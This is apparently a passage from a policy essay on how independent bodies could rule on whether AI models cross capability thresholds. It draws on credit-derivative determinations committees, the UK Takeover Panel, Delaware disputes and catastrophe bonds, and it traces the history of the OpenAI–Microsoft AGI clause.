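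Delaware's Court of Chancery drew a similar line in August 2026, in *Georgia Security Solutions v. NewCBN*. The seller of a video-monitoring business would receive up to $6 million more if revenue reached a threshold, and the buyer reported revenue just below it. The seller alleged that the buyer had pushed the founder aside, reassigned important staff and caused accounting problems. The court chose to decide those allegations itself and have the accountant measure the revenue afterward, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Decision Drawing Line Between Expert and Arbitrator* (2026). A developer whose model scored just below a threshold could also be suspected of influencing the result, because the developer controls both the model and the test conditions. An expert who could only check the score would miss that kind of interference.

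An expert of this kind could have decided whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but a court would still have had to decide whether OpenAI's table made autonomy relevant. Vague words are harder to assign to either an expert or a court. Deciding whether five hardened systems count as "many" requires knowing how well defended they are and how much they differ, but also taking a view of what "many" means. In the NewCBN case the accountant was free to interpret terms connected to the calculation. A developer could give an expert the same freedom with "many", but after *Penton* it would be wise to put this in writing.

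### The committees that declare a credit event

Traders in credit default swaps went further and let one body decide both what the contract's words meant and what had happened. A credit default swap works like insurance on a borrower's debts. The seller pays the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy or a forced reduction of what it owes. Until 2009, buyers had to notify their own sellers of a credit event, and some sellers disputed that one had occurred. Since many firms buy protection on a borrower from one firm and sell it to another, a single dispute could hold up payments along a chain of firms.

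Five regional Determinations Committees now decide for everyone who uses the standard contract of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). The members are firms that trade these contracts. DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026) lists seven banks with a vote in every region, among them Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, and three investment firms: Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO. An eighth bank, Mizuho, votes in four regions. The most important decisions need 80% of the votes. If the members don't reach 80%, three independent reviewers decide.

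The best-known decisions concerned Greece, which was trying to reduce its debts in early 2012. On March 1 the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa considered whether Greece had put private bondholders behind the European Central Bank and some national central banks in the order of repayment. It also considered whether Greece had reached an agreement with private bondholders that counted as a restructuring. ISDA's *Credit Event Has Not Occurred with Respect to Recent Questions* (2012) records that the committee unanimously answered no to both questions, but added that traders could ask again as the facts changed.

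Eight days later it unanimously found that a credit event had occurred. In between, Greece had used collective action clauses to force its exchange offer on bondholders who had not accepted it. The standard definition covered a debt reduction only if it bound all holders, and until then the plan had been voluntary. Sellers of protection had a total net exposure of about $3.2 billion, according to ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2012).

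The committee had to apply the definitions to what had already happened, and had no power to decide as a matter of policy whether sellers ought to pay. Its first decision might still have looked absurd to anyone who thought Greece was obviously failing to pay its debts. A body that ruled on AI thresholds would need to keep to the same limits. Its negative rulings would also need the same reservation, because a model that is not Critical on today's tests may turn out to be Critical when someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities.

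The committees are also fast. They received 142 questions over five years, and answered about a fifth of them within a week and 57% within 30 days, according to ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review ISDA commissioned from the law firm Linklaters. Their speed depends a lot on having detailed definitions and publicly visible events, such as bankruptcy filings, to work with, and an AI body would have neither.

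### Judges with money at stake

The members of these committees often hold contracts whose value depends on how they vote. Dan Awrey, a legal scholar quoted in the review, called this a "potentially fatal structural flaw" and warned that banks might "vote their book", meaning vote for whatever makes their own contracts pay. GlobalCapital's *ISDA Rejects Claims Of Voter Irregularity* reports that credit traders have accused members of doing this and that ISDA has rejected the accusation.

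The reviewers found broad agreement that the committees generally reach the right result, though they noted that nine of the organizations they consulted were committee members. Most of the regulators they spoke to still named conflicts of interest as their main concern. Since 2016, members have had to confirm that they have written policies on their committee work, and they now send lawyers to the meetings. The reviewers thought correct decisions weren't enough, because the market also has to believe that money didn't influence them.

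The outside reviewers are the main protection against a self-interested majority. At the end of 2015 the committee had to decide whether a Portuguese bank, Novo Banco, had suffered a credit event when the authorities imposed losses on some of its bondholders. Eleven members voted no and four voted yes, so "no" had 73% of the votes, short of the 80% it needed. The committee referred the question to outside reviewers but then found that no European panel existed, according to Euromoney's *Portugal problem stumps Isda*.

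The panel that ISDA's rules required was soon in place. Sir Bernard Rix, a retired appeal judge, and two senior barristers heard a barrister argue each side. *Novo Banco External Review* (Beltrami, Hapgood and Rix, 2016) sets out their analysis of the single question referred to them. They unanimously answered no on February 15, about seven weeks after the event. The law firm Orrick explained that only a unanimous panel could have overturned the committee's answer, because more than 60% of the committee had voted no.

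In December 2025 another panel resolved a split over the packaging company Ardagh, this time deciding that a credit event had occurred. Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) reports an estimate that the decision affected 1,100 contracts with a face value of more than $3.5 billion. Three people with no position in the market can make a decision of this size, and the industry accepts it because every trader agreed to the procedure before knowing which side they would be on, whereas AI developers already know which answer they will usually want.

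### A panel that must consent first

The UK Takeover Panel supervises bids for British listed companies. A bidder usually includes a condition that lets it withdraw after a material adverse change, but it remains bound unless the Panel agrees that it can rely on that condition. In Delaware, a buyer withdraws without asking first, and the seller has to sue.

The advertising group WPP bid more than £400 million for the media-buying company Tempus in August 2001. After the attacks of September 11, it asked to withdraw, arguing that Tempus's prospects had collapsed. The Takeover Panel had refused by early November, and WPP had to complete the purchase. The Panel allowed a bidder to withdraw only after a change of very considerable significance that struck at the heart of the purpose of the deal. It found that WPP had bid for long-term strategic reasons, which a temporary slump in advertising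 did not defeat.

The Panel was equally strict in 2020. On March 12, a company called Brigadier offered about £23 million for Moss Bros, a menswear chain. Within two weeks the government had closed all of the chain's shops. Brigadier asked to withdraw, but in May the Panel's staff ruled that it had not shown the circumstances were material enough in the context of its bid. Brigadier then bought Moss Bros.

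A rule of prior consent would suit AI thresholds well, because it stops a party from acting on its own convenient answer. A developer would have to obtain a ruling that its model is below a threshold before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company.

### Eight points to settle in advance

The disputes above suggest what a developer and an independent body would have to agree on before the first difficult case.

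1. *Who may ask for a ruling?* Anyone with a relevant swap can put a question to a Determinations Committee, but at least one member must agree to consider it, or two if the question is anonymous. This filters out frivolous questions. If only developers could ask, an AI body would never hear about the thresholds that they had quietly decided their models had not reached. Employees, customers and safety groups should be able to ask too.

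2. *Who appoints the members, and who pays?* Banks get their committee seats by trading volume, which selects the firms with the most at stake. The Takeover Panel is a better model, since its money comes largely from a charge on share trades and from fees on bids, and no single bidder can withhold it. In price disputes under Penton's contract, each side had to pay the accountants' fees in proportion to how much of its case it lost, which discourages exaggerated claims.

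3. *What exactly is the question?* The request should name the model, the threshold, the date and the version of the framework, and specify whether the body may interpret vague words. The wording should also stay fixed. The separate committee that writes the rules for credit events cannot make changes that would affect a live case, as ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025) explains.

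4. *What evidence can the body see?* The Determinations Committees may use only information that is public or that they can publish. A credit event can therefore occur without anyone being able to prove it to them. This has become a serious problem as more companies borrow privately, and in July 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Resolutions in Lieu of Meeting* (2026) ordered a draft procedure for showing them confidential documents. Nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model is confidential, so an AI body would need such a procedure from the start.

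5. *How long does it have?* Thirty to 45 days is normal for an accountant. If a panel of outside reviewers on a credit event cannot decide within its timetable, a new panel replaces it. Thirty days would be slow for an AI model already in use, so the body would also need the power to order temporary precautions within a day or two.

6. *What happens if the body is silent or split?* If no committee member accepts a question about a credit event, traders go back to notifying one another. If the Takeover Panel does not consent, the bidder stays bound. For AI, silence should leave the precautions in place, because the developer is the party best able to supply whatever evidence is missing.

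7. *Is the ruling final?* A committee's decision binds every standard contract, and traders can't reargue it one by one. An AI ruling could be equally final on the evidence considered, provided that anyone with new evidence could ask again.

8. *What does the body publish?* ISDA's FAQ promised that every member's vote would be public. Reasons have been harder to obtain. In Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a draft from March, the committees would try to publish the key factors behind each decision but would leave out dissenting views unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. Dissents are especially useful when a term is vague, because they show how close the case was.

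### How the proposals for AI compare

Anthropic has the most detailed written plan for outside review of the three developers discussed here. Under the July version of its policy, reviewers would receive its Risk Reports with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect its legal rights. Within 30 days, they would publish their views on the reasoning, the level of risk, and whether the redactions in the public version were reasonable. They could criticize Anthropic freely as long as they kept its secrets.

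A reviewing organization can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. The organization's success should not depend entirely on keeping AI companies as clients. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve them.

The plan is weaker on the other points. The reviewers comment on a whole report and do not have to rule on whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic promises to spend some time on their follow-up questions but does not promise to let them test the model. They receive the report up to a week after the board does, by which time the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic does not have to change anything if the reviewers disagree.

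The biggest gap is in what triggers a review. Anthropic must commission one only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, a label that Anthropic applies. If it wrongly concluded that a model was below its threshold for automated research, it would not have to bring in a reviewer. The Trust can ask for a review at any time, and no one else outside the company's management could force an outside check of that mistake. Anthropic can also commission reviews voluntarily, and METR has published one.

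Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment and suggests that, until governments act, standards organizations and auditors might enforce high standards through voluntary agreements. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which The Midas Project describes as starting to build the infrastructure for such checks, could help with methods and access to evidence. But an auditor normally reports on whether a company has followed its rules. The developer's chief executive still decides whether a trigger has been met, unless the developer promises to accept the auditor's answer.

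Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, have proposed a more powerful arrangement. As The Midas Project summarizes it, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, and would license and supervise private bodies that compete to develop the technical methods for achieving them. This would give a verifier legal authority without requiring officials to design tests for hacking ability.

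But if developers can choose among competing verifiers, they could pick the most lenient, and verifiers could be lenient to attract customers. The government could withdraw a lenient verifier's license, but only if it detected the leniency. Assigning verifiers at random would be a simpler protection. In 2012 ISDA randomly chose the investment firms on its committees from those large enough to qualify.

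In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The panel was meant to protect the two companies from each other. Of all these plans, only the licensing scheme could easily let an outsider make binding decisions on behalf of the public, and The Midas Project notes that no institution of that kind exists yet.

### Whether such a body could work

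There may be too few people to staff an independent body. Many of those who know how to test the most advanced models work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one, and Anthropic admits that no well-established organizations do this kind of review. Even the credit committees have trouble finding members. Their rules allow for five investment firms, but only three serve. The 2024 review attributed the shortage to the work, which often comes at short notice, and to the fear of lawsuits and investigations.

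But a ruling does not take many people. Three reviewers decided each of the disputed credit events, and the 2024 review said it would not be difficult to find qualified lawyers, such as retired judges, as independent members. An AI panel could use a retired judge for the meaning of the words and two technical specialists for the tests, and government laboratories could lend staff to run them. The workload would probably be manageable, since all five credit committees together receive fewer than 30 questions a year. Paying the specialists well and barring them from working for a developer for some years afterward would deal with part of the conflict of interest, though the restriction would put off some good candidates.

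Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. In February 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) discussed letting members read private loan documents in a closed library after signing confidentiality agreements. It worried about breaches of confidence, and about how this would look to traders who were not on a committee. For AI, a leak could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. An AI body can't copy the credit committees' membership, because rival developers would be reading each other's secrets. Its staff could run tests on the developer's computers, so the model never left the building, and could publish their conclusions without the dangerous details. Some risk of a leak would remain, as it does with every employee who has the same access.

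Members might also grow too close to the industry. The credit committees may have had a milder form of this problem. Several people told the 2024 reviewers that committee members were reluctant to cast a minority vote and had become rather cautious in interpreting the evidence, though the reviewers had no reason to think this had changed any result. Single fixed terms would remove the hope of reappointment, and published dissents would make disagreement look normal. Neither would help much if every qualified person had learned the same assumptions at the same few companies, which is a reason to include members from fields such as computer security and public health.

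The Midas Project itself objects that independent auditing achieves little when the standards demand little. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thin document it wrote for SB 53, because the document is easy to comply with. The group prefers the arrangement in American accounting, where a specialist non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that auditors apply to listed companies, so the companies don't write their own. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board.

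The objection is right about missing promises but less convincing about vague ones. A body that ruled on "many" in one case and gave its reasons would make the word more definite for the next case, much as Delaware's judges did with "material". It could also hold every developer that used similar wording to the same reading. But it could not add a duty that a developer had left out. For example, if it ruled that a model had reached the top tier for hacking ability in OpenAI's legal document, OpenAI could explain why it accepted the remaining risk and continue development.

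## How OpenAI and Microsoft handled the arrival of AGI in their contract

Between 2019 and 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft tried several ways of deciding whether AGI, a vague trigger in their contract, had arrived. They gave the decision to OpenAI's board, reportedly added a financial condition, and later required an outside panel to confirm OpenAI's answer. In April 2026 they replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Meanwhile, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, asked two courts to decide whether AGI had arrived. Nobody ever announced a decision, although both companies knew the models well and billions of dollars depended on the answer.

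### The board's decision

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI in order to describe a goal. Microsoft's license came to depend on the definition in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The license would not cover AGI. Fortune (2019) quoted Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, as saying that the company could also withhold pre-AGI technology if licensing it would conflict with its mission.

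In the same announcement, Brockman described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. That is more demanding than the Charter's definition, which a system might meet by doing ordinary office work better than people, even if it lacked a world expert's command of physics. The companies used the Charter's version in their 36-page contract, which became public only as an exhibit in Musk's 2026 trial. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter uses the plural "systems", so a company with fifty specialized models might satisfy the Charter but not the contract.

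In 2023, OpenAI's position was that the six directors of its nonprofit parent would decide when it had "attained AGI", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Microsoft therefore stood to gain from a late declaration, which would let it keep its rights to more powerful models. OpenAI's interests were mixed. An early declaration would let it keep its best technology to itself or offer it to others, but the company relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

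OpenAI's board changed in November 2023, when the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. Microsoft had no seat on the board. But in text messages that GeekWire found among court filings, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer discussed possible new directors with Altman and rejected some of them, one with the words "Strong strong no". Musk's side had selected these documents to support his case, so they give a partial picture. They still show that Microsoft, which had the most to lose if the board declared AGI, had a say in who joined the board.

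### Musk asks a court to decide

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court on February 29, 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked the court to rule that GPT-4, released a year earlier, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's license, and to rule the same about Q*, a system OpenAI was reportedly developing. He argued that the new directors lacked expertise in AI and had "every reason to delay" a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI, so they would put it off indefinitely.

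His evidence was mostly exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on a test of verbal reasoning. Microsoft's own researchers had also written that it could reasonably be viewed as an early "yet still incomplete" version of AGI. But the definition refers to work, and passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job. GPT-4 could not do most jobs without close supervision, so it was probably not even a borderline case. A court could have reached that conclusion without deciding where the boundary was.

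Musk's first lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI's models were AGI. He dropped it a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. He sued again in federal court that August. In the part of the new complaint reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), he asked the court to declare the whole license void or, alternatively, to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4o and other new OpenAI models were AGI.

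That request was not among the three claims that went to trial in spring 2026. GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft* lists them as breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, but a successful appeal on those three claims would not by itself produce a ruling on AGI.

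### The $100 billion condition

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a narrower condition in 2023 (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the old definition, so a system would have to both outperform people at most valuable work and be this profitable.

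The condition protected Microsoft, one of those investors, because OpenAI could not end the license by declaring AGI while its systems were still losing money. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The amount was also very large. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an email at the time that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

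Despite the precise figure, somebody would have had to forecast what a system could earn, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits. That forecast would depend on prices, competition and OpenAI's own spending. The condition is also a poor test of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot funded by advertising, while a system that could do almost any job might earn little if rivals sold something similar cheaply. The condition makes more sense as a test of whether Microsoft and the other early investors could expect to be repaid in full.

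The Information's source also said that Microsoft would get access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, declaring AGI before then would have taken much less from Microsoft than OpenAI's public statements suggested. The two companies were reportedly already considering removing the clause.

### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a public mission alongside profit. Microsoft's investment gave it the right to approve such changes, as one of its executives confirmed in testimony reported by GeekWire. The two companies agreed on the restructuring and a new contract together. On October 28, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

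Under the new terms, once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, about 20% according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then too, or in 2030 if that came first. Microsoft would also lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and outside developers would no longer have to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to reach OpenAI's models.

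In 2019, the trigger was meant to keep AGI out of a commercial license, but by 2025 Microsoft's license for models and products ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft would have the models whether or not the trigger was met, and the trigger mainly determined how much OpenAI paid and whether Microsoft had to share.

These terms gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early, although Musk had accused the board of wanting to delay. Once the panel verified a declaration, OpenAI could keep the fifth of its revenue that it had been paying Microsoft. With revenue of $30 billion a year, for example, each year without a verified declaration would cost it about $6 billion. Microsoft had the opposite interest, with one exception. It could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology, it had to stay within limits on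 computing power until AGI was "declared". A declaration would therefore have given Microsoft more freedom, even before the panel "verified" it and the payments ended. If the panel rejected the declaration, the companies might have disagreed about whether the limits still applied.

A panel with no stake in the answer was a sensible response to these incentives, but the companies' announcement left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the panel.

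- *Members.* They named no experts, and didn't say how many there would be or in what field. An economist and a computer scientist might have very different ideas about what counts as most economically valuable work.

- *Appointment.* They called the panel independent without explaining who would choose its members, pay them or replace them.

- *Standard.* They did not publish the definition that the panel would apply or say whether the $100 billion condition was still part of it. Nor did they say whether the panel would decide the question afresh or only check that OpenAI's declaration was reasonable.

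- *Deadline.* They gave no time limit. A slow panel would have benefited Microsoft, which would keep receiving payments while the experts deliberated.

The published terms also fall short of the earlier list of what an independent body needs, because they limit who may ask for a ruling. The panel's work began with a declaration by OpenAI, and the announcement described no way for Microsoft, an employee or a member of the public to ask the experts for a ruling if OpenAI made no declaration.

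On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged, but they again published neither the definition nor the process (OpenAI, 2026).

In late 2025 Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. The payments continued, and the February statement described the revenue share as unchanged. Evidently neither company treated his remark as a declaration of AGI, but they never told the public what form a declaration had to take.

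### Amazon's condition

Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a large part of Amazon's contribution to the February funding could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. Reuters gives no definition of AGI for this deal and does not say who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved it.

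If the report is right, for two months OpenAI had two financial reasons to declare AGI, since a declaration might have released Amazon's money and ended the payments to Microsoft. But a public offering would also satisfy Amazon's condition, and anyone can see whether a company has gone public. If the offering came first, the companies could avoid an argument about AGI.

### The April 2026 revision

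On April 27, 2026, the companies announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI (2026) said the percentage would stay the same but the total would be capped at an undisclosed amount. Microsoft's license for models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of its own revenue from selling OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

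OpenAI gave up the chance to end its revenue-share payments early by declaring AGI. In return, it got a cap on the total and could sell in more places. Microsoft gave up exclusivity, but a declaration could no longer stop the payments. Since neither company could gain on the revenue share from an early or late declaration, that part of the contract no longer required anyone to decide whether AGI had arrived.

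Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. They were probably right, but their conclusion is an inference from the phrase about technology progress. The companies mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. They also did not say what would happen to Microsoft's rights to research methods, which could end under the October terms when the panel verified AGI.

The revision also made OpenAI's statements about AGI less important. If OpenAI had advertised a new model as AGI under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether the advertisement was a declaration. Under the April terms, OpenAI owes Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue whatever it says about AGI. Such an advertisement could still matter to Amazon if Amazon's reported condition remains open, but it would be weak evidence that OpenAI had met a contractual definition.

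### Why the companies dropped the clause

One explanation is that nobody could have decided whether the trigger had occurred. The Reuters column, written before the April revision, gives several reasons: it is unclear which humans a system has to outperform, the value of many jobs is hard to define, and a system may be able to do a job but not yet be doing it for legal or ethical reasons. Google researchers had complained in 2023 that the definition was neither concrete nor easy to observe.

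The two chief executives didn't agree on a test either. Nadella dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark would be 10% growth in the world economy. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he agreed to a panel that would have to apply it. A panel that used Nadella's test might have kept OpenAI paying for decades, whereas Altman seemed to think AGI had already arrived.

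But the companies never used the panel, so they can't have abandoned it because it failed. Three experts with a written definition and the power to interpret it could have reached an answer, as outside reviewers do for disputed credit events, even if many people disagreed with that answer. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because AGI was as hard to define in February 2026, when the companies reaffirmed the clause, as it was in April, when they replaced it.

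The other explanation is commercial. OpenAI and Microsoft published the same statement, which said they wanted "flexibility" and "certainty". The statement is weak evidence of motive, because the companies would be unlikely to say so publicly if they had spent seven years unable to agree on what their contract meant. The events between February and April are better evidence. According to The Information, as summarized by The Decoder, the negotiations began because OpenAI planned to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might violate their contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over a few weeks. Microsoft had reasons to bargain other than AGI, and so did OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

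Altman also told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer making deals that ended with AGI, because AGI was a "near-term thing". He was worried about how soon the trigger would come, which is a different problem from not knowing whether it had come. Even if the companies had found a perfect test for AGI, a buyer of OpenAI's shares would not have known whether the company would hand over a fifth of its revenue for one more year or for ten. Fixed dates and a cap remove that uncertainty.

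The commercial explanation therefore better accounts for when the companies acted and what they chose instead. Vagueness probably made the clause riskier to keep, because it could lead to a lawsuit as well as be triggered at a bad time. Reuters had thought a contractual dispute over AGI almost inevitable, but the companies avoided one by rewriting the contract before either invoked the clause.

They could do this because the trigger by then controlled little besides money and access, which two companies are free to tie to a date instead. A developer can't replace a threshold for hacking ability with a date, because a model may become dangerous well before or after any date chosen in advance. The public had the most to gain from the original rule excluding AGI from Microsoft's license, but it had no part in the negotiations.

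## The view that triggers should be measurable enough to need no judge

A test score might stand in for a dangerous ability, which a date can't do. If a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50% on a named test, anyone who knows the score can tell whether the model is over the limit. Nobody has to interpret words like "many" or "material", so a developer that dislikes the answer can't get a different one by reinterpreting the trigger.

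Reuters recommended this approach in its column on the AGI clause and gave two examples from other industries. Buyers of biotech companies often agree to pay more later if the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date, which leaves little to dispute. The column's main example was catastrophe bonds, which have had both arguable triggers and exact ones.

### Catastrophe bonds

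An insurer or a government that fears a hurricane can raise money from investors through a *catastrophe bond*. If the hurricane comes, the insurer or government keeps some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends, after earning a high rate of interest.

The contract has to define the disaster. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2012), a professional body for insurance mathematicians, lists the main ways to do this. An *indemnity trigger* depends on the losses of the insurer that arranged the bond, an *index trigger* on insured losses across the industry, and a *parametric trigger* on a physical measurement, such as the wind speed at a particular station.

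A dispute over losses from Hurricane Ike in 2008 shows what can go wrong with an indemnity trigger. In July 2011 Glacier Re, a company that insures other insurers, claimed nearly $27 million from investors in bonds it had arranged through a vehicle called Nelson Re. Deloitte & Touche had to verify the claim, but said it could not calculate the loss until the two sides agreed whether the bonds covered certain policies that had begun before June 7, 2008. Glacier Re started arbitration in January 2012, as the trade news site Artemis reported in *Glacier Reinsurance takes Nelson Re Ltd. to arbitration seeking $20m+ settlement*.

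The claimant in the Nelson Re arbitration dropped its claim thirteen months later without a ruling, possibly because it had found it couldn't win, according to Artemis' *Nelson Re arbitration withdrawn, notes upgraded, principal to be repaid in full*. The investors recovered all their money but couldn't access it during the dispute. Reuters calls this a five-year legal fight, although the formal dispute lasted less than two years. A wind-speed trigger would have prevented the dispute, because payment would not have depended on which policies the bonds covered.

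New catastrophe bonds increasingly use indemnity triggers, although Reuters also writes that the bonds have since moved toward triggers that are easier to observe. Indemnity triggers accounted for 73% of new bonds by value in 2024, almost 76% in 2025 and almost 78% in 2026 so far, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026). Disputes have been rare. When the Nelson Re bonds matured in 2013, theirs was the only long, formal dispute over a payout in more than 275 deals, according to Artemis' *Nelson Re cat bond saga comes to a close as notes mature*.

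Insurers accept some risk of a dispute because a parametric trigger exposes them to *basis risk*, the risk that the measured number does not match the event it stands for. When Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024, Jamaica had a $150 million bond that would pay out only if air pressure fell to a set level (lower pressure means a stronger storm). The prime minister declared the island a disaster area, but the pressure did not fall that far, and Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the investors kept their money. Insurance Journal (2025) later described this as a narrow miss.

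In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa did meet the conditions on pressure and path. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculation, and the World Bank (2025) announced a full payout on November 7. The process took less time than Glacier Re had spent waiting for its accountants' first reply. Jamaica seems to have thought the bargain worthwhile, since it took out $200 million of new cover in May 2026 (World Bank, *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*, 2026).

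### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds and similar contracts that would pay the world's poorest countries if a dangerous outbreak spread across borders. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

- at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries to which the Bank lends
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
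- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- confirmed cases making up more than 20% of all cases
- exponential growth in the number of cases in the Bank's borrowing countries

AIR Worldwide checked the growth condition every week, using data from that week and the next. Insurance Insider ILS reported that the final condition was still unmet on April 9, 2020, when much of the world was in lockdown. A week later, AIR announced that the outbreak had met it in the period starting on March 31. So even an exact trigger can be met more than two weeks before anyone can determine that it has been.

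The contracts set the payout at $195.84 million across two classes of cover. For a coronavirus, Class B paid its full $150 million and Class A paid 16.67% of its $275 million. The reinsurers' part arrived on April 24 and the part from the bonds on May 15, according to the World Bank's *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)* page. All of the money had reached the 64 recipient countries by the end of September.

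Nobody seems to have litigated any of this, but people disagree about whether the bonds worked. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on January 30, eleven weeks before AIR's announcement. The World Bank replies that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62% of the world's total, so the money came early in their own epidemics. That figure may make the bonds look better than they were, since countries that test few people report few cases. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, points out that the payout was larger than all the public money put into the scheme.

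The bonds paid nothing for another epidemic, the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. It killed more than 2,000 people, but almost all of them were in one country, and the insurance covered only outbreaks that crossed borders. The World Bank sent $50 million from a separate cash fund, which a committee could release on its own judgment. The Bank did not renew the pandemic insurance when it expired in July 2020.

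### Why lawyers often choose vague words

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers set the content of a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone acts, while courts set much of the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, afterward, when they apply it to a particular driver. Rules take more work to write, because someone has to determine the right answer in advance, but they are easier to follow and enforce.

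The choice between a precise rule and a standard depends largely on how often people will use the law. Suppose a rule costs $1 million more to develop than a standard but saves $50,000 each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 20 uses, counting both trials and consultations with a lawyer before acting. Speeding is common, so a numerical limit makes sense. A capability threshold may apply to only a few dozen models before the technology changes and the threshold has to be rewritten, which favors a standard.

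But Kaplow's comparison assumes that an official will eventually say what the standard means, as Strine did with "material". Most AI commitments have no such official. A developer that writes a vague threshold avoids the work of writing a precise one, and no one may ever clarify it.

Albert Choi and George Triantis applied similar reasoning to material adverse change clauses in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010). They argued that merger lawyers leave these clauses vague on purpose. The parties could let the buyer withdraw if earnings fall by 20%, but earnings are a noisy measure of a company's value, and the seller can manipulate them, for example by cutting research or booking sales early. A better set of measures would be expensive to negotiate. A judge looking back at the whole episode can choose the evidence that turned out to matter. Choi and Triantis also saw some value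 in the expense of a trial, which discourages buyers from invoking the clause on weak grounds.

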